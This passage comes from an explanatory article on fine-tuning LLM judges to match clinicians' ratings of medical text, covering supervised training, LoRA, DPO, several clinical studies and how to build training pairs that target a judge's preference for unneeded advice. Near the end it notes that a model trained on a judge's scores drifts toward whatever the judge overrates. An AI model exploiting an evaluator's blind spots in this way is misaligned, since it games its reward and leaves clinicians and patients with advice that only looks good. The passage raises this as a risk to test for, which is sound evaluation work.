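Judges may also be better at penalising unneeded advice than at noticing that needed advice is missing, just as they detected added statements in visit notes more reliably than missing facts. If so, a judge given a general instruction to penalise unneeded recommendations and reward needed ones might mainly do the former. A separate yes-or-no item for each needed recommendation would probably reduce this risk, as fact-by-fact checks did for the notes.

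## Fine-tuning the judge on clinicians' ratings

If a judge still credits unneeded advice after changes to the rubric and instructions, a developer can fine-tune it, which means training it further on clinicians' ratings to bring its ratings closer to theirs. This takes far more work than rewriting a prompt and requires a model the developer can retrain. The MedJUDGE review by Li and colleagues found that 11 of 49 healthcare studies trained a judge on example ratings and 3 used preferences between outputs.

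No clinical study appears to have fine-tuned a judge specifically to reduce its preference for recommendations or longer text. The existing studies measure whether training brings a judge's scores closer to clinicians' scores overall, which may or may not reduce either bias.

### How the training works

Each training example combines the prompt the judge will receive in use (the case, the text to grade and the rubric) with the rating clinicians gave. Several clinicians should rate the texts independently, because a judge trained on one person's ratings learns that person's habits. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used seven physicians' ratings of 200 LLM-written summaries of patients' records. Not every physician had rated every summary, so the researchers repeated some ratings in the training data until all seven physicians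 counted equally.

Supervised fine-tuning makes the clinicians' rating more likely. An LLM assigns a probability to each score it could write, and training reduces

loss = −log p(clinicians' score, given the prompt).

Suppose clinicians gave the antibiotic answer in the sore-throat example a 1, but the judge assigns a probability of 10% to a 1 and 60% to a 5. The loss is 2.30. If training raises the probability of a 1 to 60%, the loss falls to 0.51.

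Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of computer memory. Many developers therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original matrix of parameters W and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared dimension, and α scales the correction. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

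Supervised training shows the judge the right rating, but not which wrong ratings to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives it two ratings of the same text, one preferred and one rejected. If p₀ is a rating's probability before this training and p₁ its probability afterwards, DPO reduces

loss = −log σ(β[log(p₁/p₀) for the preferred rating − log(p₁/p₀) for the rejected rating]),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β limits how far the judge drifts from its starting point. If training swaps the two probabilities in the antibiotic example, so that a 1 gets 60% and a 5 gets 10%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.15 with a β of 0.5.

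Finally, the developer tests the judge on material it didn't see in training, using new cases to check whether it memorised the old ones and text by new writers to check whether it depends on a familiar style. Texts from another hospital are the hardest test, because the records and local treatment practices may differ.

### Summaries of patients' records

Croxford and colleagues trained two open models on 160 of the summaries and tested them on the other 40. Each summary condensed a patient's earlier visits for a doctor about to see that patient, and the rubric covered nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and succinctness. The table compares the trained judges with prompted ones. A positive difference means the judge gave higher scores than the physicians did.

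| Judge | Method | Intraclass correlation | Median difference from physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Prompt with five examples | 0.818 | 0 |
| o3-mini | Three copies that discuss the scores | 0.768 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | Prompt only | 0.733 | +1 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | Supervised training | 0.740 | +1 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | Supervised training and DPO | 0.746 | +1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt only | 0.332 | 0 |
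| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised training | 0.356 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised training and DPO | 0.560 | 0 |

The best judge was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, used without fine-tuning. It took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents per summary, compared with ten minutes and about $50 for a physician. Fine-tuning improved Llama a lot, but it remained well behind o3-mini. Mixtral barely improved, although a single DPO run took 60 hours on two high-end processors.

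In the version with three copies of o3-mini, one leaned towards high scores, one towards low scores, and the third made the decision. For one summary, the first two both gave full marks for organisation and the third accepted this. The physicians' median was 3, and a single o3-mini also gave it a 3.

The DPO training was meant to make the judges less lenient. For each summary, the preferred rating was the physicians' median, and the rejected rating was that median with every score raised by one point. But Mixtral's median score remained a point too high, and Llama's scores, which had been too low after supervised training, went up. Like ordinary correlation, the form of intraclass correlation that Croxford and colleagues used does not show when a judge scores every summary too high by the same amount.

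The trained Mixtral judges did surprisingly well on a different task, grading lists of diagnoses drawn from another hospital's records. The intraclass correlation was 0.596 without training, 0.641 with supervised training and 0.666 when DPO was added. This gain was larger than on the original task, but the test had only 31 summaries and the confidence intervals overlap. The prompted o3-mini again did best, at 0.710.

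### Yes-or-no decisions about Chinese medical answers

A small trained judge can outperform a much larger prompted one when it has more data and a simpler question to answer. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on 52,209 decisions by physicians about whether answers from 12 LLMs met a criterion. They then tested it on 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 other LLMs, which two separate groups of physicians had graded.

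The measure was macro-F1. For the label "met", with TP correct uses of the label, FP wrong uses and FN missed ones,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met", so a judge can't score well by always choosing the commoner label.

| Judge | Physician group 1 | Physician group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
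| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

The two groups of physicians agreed with each other at an average of 0.772, less closely than the trained judge agreed with each group. This doesn't make the judge better than a physician. If two physicians each make independent mistakes on 10% of decisions, they will agree on 82%, but a judge that has learned what physicians usually decide could agree with each of them on 90%.

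The comparison with GPT-5.1 probably overstates the trained judge's advantage. GPT-5.1 had a strict prompt and marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the physicians. A more lenient prompt might have narrowed the gap. The rise from 0.777 to 0.826 is a better estimate of the effect of training.

Some of that rise may come from familiar cases. The physicians graded 23 models' answers to 250 cases, and the 12 training models and 11 test models also add up to 23. The judge was therefore probably trained on the same cases and criteria it was tested on, with answers from different models. It could have learned that most models fail a particular criterion and predicted accordingly. A baseline that gives each criterion its most common training label would show how much this matters. The test is good evidence that the judge works on answers from new models, but not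 on new cases or another country's medicine.

Closer agreement with physicians also does not mean that the judge favours advice less, because physicians can correctly mark a criterion as met when the advice is unneeded. The physicians who wrote the rubrics used a general list as a guide, which covers whether treatment recommendations include follow-up advice, lifestyle guidance, and both drug and non-drug options. Other items discourage needless referrals and redundant content, but Zheng and colleagues leave explicit penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

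The physicians' own answers suggest that the rubrics favour saying more. Other physicians found that these answers, to 285 of the cases, met 34% of the criteria, compared with 51% to 54% for the LLMs' answers to the 250 test cases. The LLMs may have given better answers, but if they scored higher because they covered more, a judge trained on these decisions would reward coverage too.

### Radiology reports from a second dataset

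Training can also make a judge worse on data from other sources. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, compared judges that check a radiology report against a reference report. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on 1,486 pairs from RaTE-Eval, a dataset of reports from nine types of imaging that experts scored from 0 to 5. They tested the model on other RaTE-Eval reports and on RadEval, a set of chest X-ray reports in which experts counted the errors.

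They also introduced VERT, a prompt that asks for an overall score directly. An older method, GREEN, has the judge list matching findings and errors, then calculates a score from the list. CRIMSON and FineRadScore are newer and finer-grained. FineRadScore, for example, corrects a report line by line and rates the severity of each correction. The table shows agreement with the experts as Kendall's tau. GPT-4.1 mini was the judge for all the prompted methods.

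| Method | RaTE-Eval | RadEval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-30B | 0.578 | 0.185 |
| VERT | 0.447 | 0.371 |
| GREEN | 0.420 | 0.332 |
| CRIMSON | 0.218 | 0.264 |
| FineRadScore | 0.137 | 0.173 |
| Total errors listed under GREEN | 0.197 | 0.561 |

On RaTE-Eval, the fine-tuned judge beat every prompted judge. The best prompted judge without examples in its prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 with VERT, scored 0.463. The fine-tuned judge graded the whole test set in 36 seconds, while Claude took about 22 minutes. On RadEval, however, the fine-tuned judge did half as well as GPT-4.1 mini with VERT.

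The change in what the experts recorded may explain part of the drop. In the last row of the table, a total of errors agrees well with experts who counted errors and poorly with experts who gave an overall score. But VERT also produces an overall score, and its agreement fell only from 0.447 to 0.371. The fine-tuned judge probably learned something specific to the RaTE-Eval reports or to the experts who scored them.

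Putting rated examples in the prompt carried less risk than fine-tuning. With ten RaTE-Eval examples, GPT-4.1 mini improved from 0.445 to 0.487 on that dataset and fell only from 0.359 to 0.349 on RadEval. The models differ, so this isn't a direct comparison with fine-tuning, but a developer with a few dozen ratings could try prompting first.

Direct scoring did better than the finer-grained methods on both datasets, although the error total shows that no method was best for every purpose. A single score is also harder to inspect. If a judge gives a report 4 out of 5, the developer can't see whether the judge overlooked an unneeded follow-up scan. None of RadEval's error categories covers recommendations, so Bologna and colleagues could not measure such oversights.

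### Training pairs that isolate the advice

The nearest example of training against a bias comes from outside medicine. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* took pairs of answers in which one was better, altered the worse answer to make it more attractive to a biased judge, and trained judges to keep preferring the better one. Training worked best when it compared the better answer with both the original and altered versions of the worse answer at once.

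Sometimes the alteration made the worse answer the better one. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* reports that leaving those pairs in the training data made the judge more biased and worse on most general tests. In a clinical version, clinicians would have to check every pair, because an added recommendation may be what the worse answer lacked.

To isolate a preference for recommendations, the two answers in a pair should be the same length and differ in only one sentence. The table gives three such pairs, each built on an otherwise sound answer.

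| Case | Better answer adds | Worse answer adds | Mistake this pair prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral sore throat | A suitable dose of paracetamol | A course of amoxicillin | Crediting any precise prescription |
| Bacterial sore throat that needs an antibiotic | A course of amoxicillin | A neutral remark | Penalising antibiotics, or all advice |
| Normal blood test that needs no action | A neutral remark | A repeat test next week | Assuming that some advice is always better than none |

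The amoxicillin sentence is wrong in the first case and right in the second, so a judge must read the case to grade both correctly. The blood-test pair matters because if the better answer always contained advice, the dataset would teach the judge the preference it was supposed to remove.

The data should also include some pairs of unequal length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested general judges on answers padded with filler and on answers cut short. Three of the five judges preferred the padded answers, one was nearly neutral, and Claude preferred the shorter ones. All five usually preferred complete answers to truncated ones. Training that only penalised length would be unnecessary for the nearly neutral judge and could make it worse at recognising a complete answer.

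If the developer uses DPO, the rejected ratings should be the judge's actual mistakes. Suppose the judge gives the antibiotic answer a 5 and clinicians give it a 1. The rejected rating should then be the 5. Creating it by adding a point to the clinicians' score, as in the study of record summaries, would train the judge to prefer a 1 to a 2, which doesn't address its error. For the plain answer, which this judge underrates, the rejected rating should be lower than the clinicians' score.

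The developer must keep all versions of a case in the same set when dividing the data. If the paracetamol version is in the training set and the amoxicillin version is in the test set, the judge could pass by recognising the case.

### How the training can fail

Clinicians may also favour recommendations. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, dietitians and psychologists liked actionable steps, and the surgeons who reviewed rubrics for *CLR-voyance* wanted exhaustive answers. If clinicians score unneeded advice 0.5 points higher than filler of the same length, a judge trained perfectly on their ratings will do the same. The bias B defined earlier, the judge's gain minus the clinicians' gain, will then be zero, and training will appear to have succeeded even though the judge still scores unneeded advice higher than filler.

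A developer can reduce this risk by asking clinicians to mark each recommendation as indicated or not for the patient before they give an overall score. The developer can then train the judge directly on those marks. A second group of clinicians could check a sample of the marks against guidelines.

Bad advice may also be too rare in the training data. In the study of evidence-sufficiency prompting, physicians called 6.7% of ordinary answers unsafe. At that rate, collecting 500 unsafe examples would require physicians to read about 7,500 answers. With fewer unsafe examples, the judge can reduce its average loss by learning to call nearly everything safe. The labels in *ClinConsensus* are nearly balanced, with 47.1% of the training decisions "met", but this does not solve the problem because an unmet criterion usually means that the answer omits something, not that its advice is wrong.

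Writing bad answers on purpose takes less work than collecting models' real mistakes, but the invented answers may be too easy to spot. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which researchers wrote 35 plausible answers that contradicted medical consensus, and five LLM judges caught almost all of them. The test set should therefore include mistakes that models made without being told to.

Adding bad answers to the training data also raises the judge's estimate of how likely an answer is to be bad. Suppose half of the training answers contain bad advice, but only 5% of answers in the clinic do. If the judge estimates an 80% chance that an answer is bad, the odds are 4 to 1. Correcting for the lower rate in the clinic multiplies those odds by 5/95, which gives about 0.21 to 1, or a 17% chance. Without this correction, the judge would flag far too many sound answers.

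The text a judge rates will change as developers release new models. In *ClinConsensus*, the trained judge agreed well with physicians on answers by 11 models that were not in its training data, which is reassuring. But there is no indication that anyone had trained those models to score well with that judge. If a developer uses the judge's scores to train the next model, that model's answers will shift towards whatever the judge overrates, and the judge's training data may contain no examples of such answers. Clinical guidelines also change, so advice that clinicians marked as appropriate one year may be wrong the next.

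Li and colleagues recommend testing a fine-tuned judge on independent clinical data and rechecking it for bias after every round of retraining. The same check makes sense whenever the model that writes the text changes, even if the judge does not. At the 6.7% rate, a random sample of 50 new answers would contain only three or four unsafe ones. The developer should therefore also insert suitable and unsuitable recommendations of equal length into the new model's answers and have clinicians score both versions.
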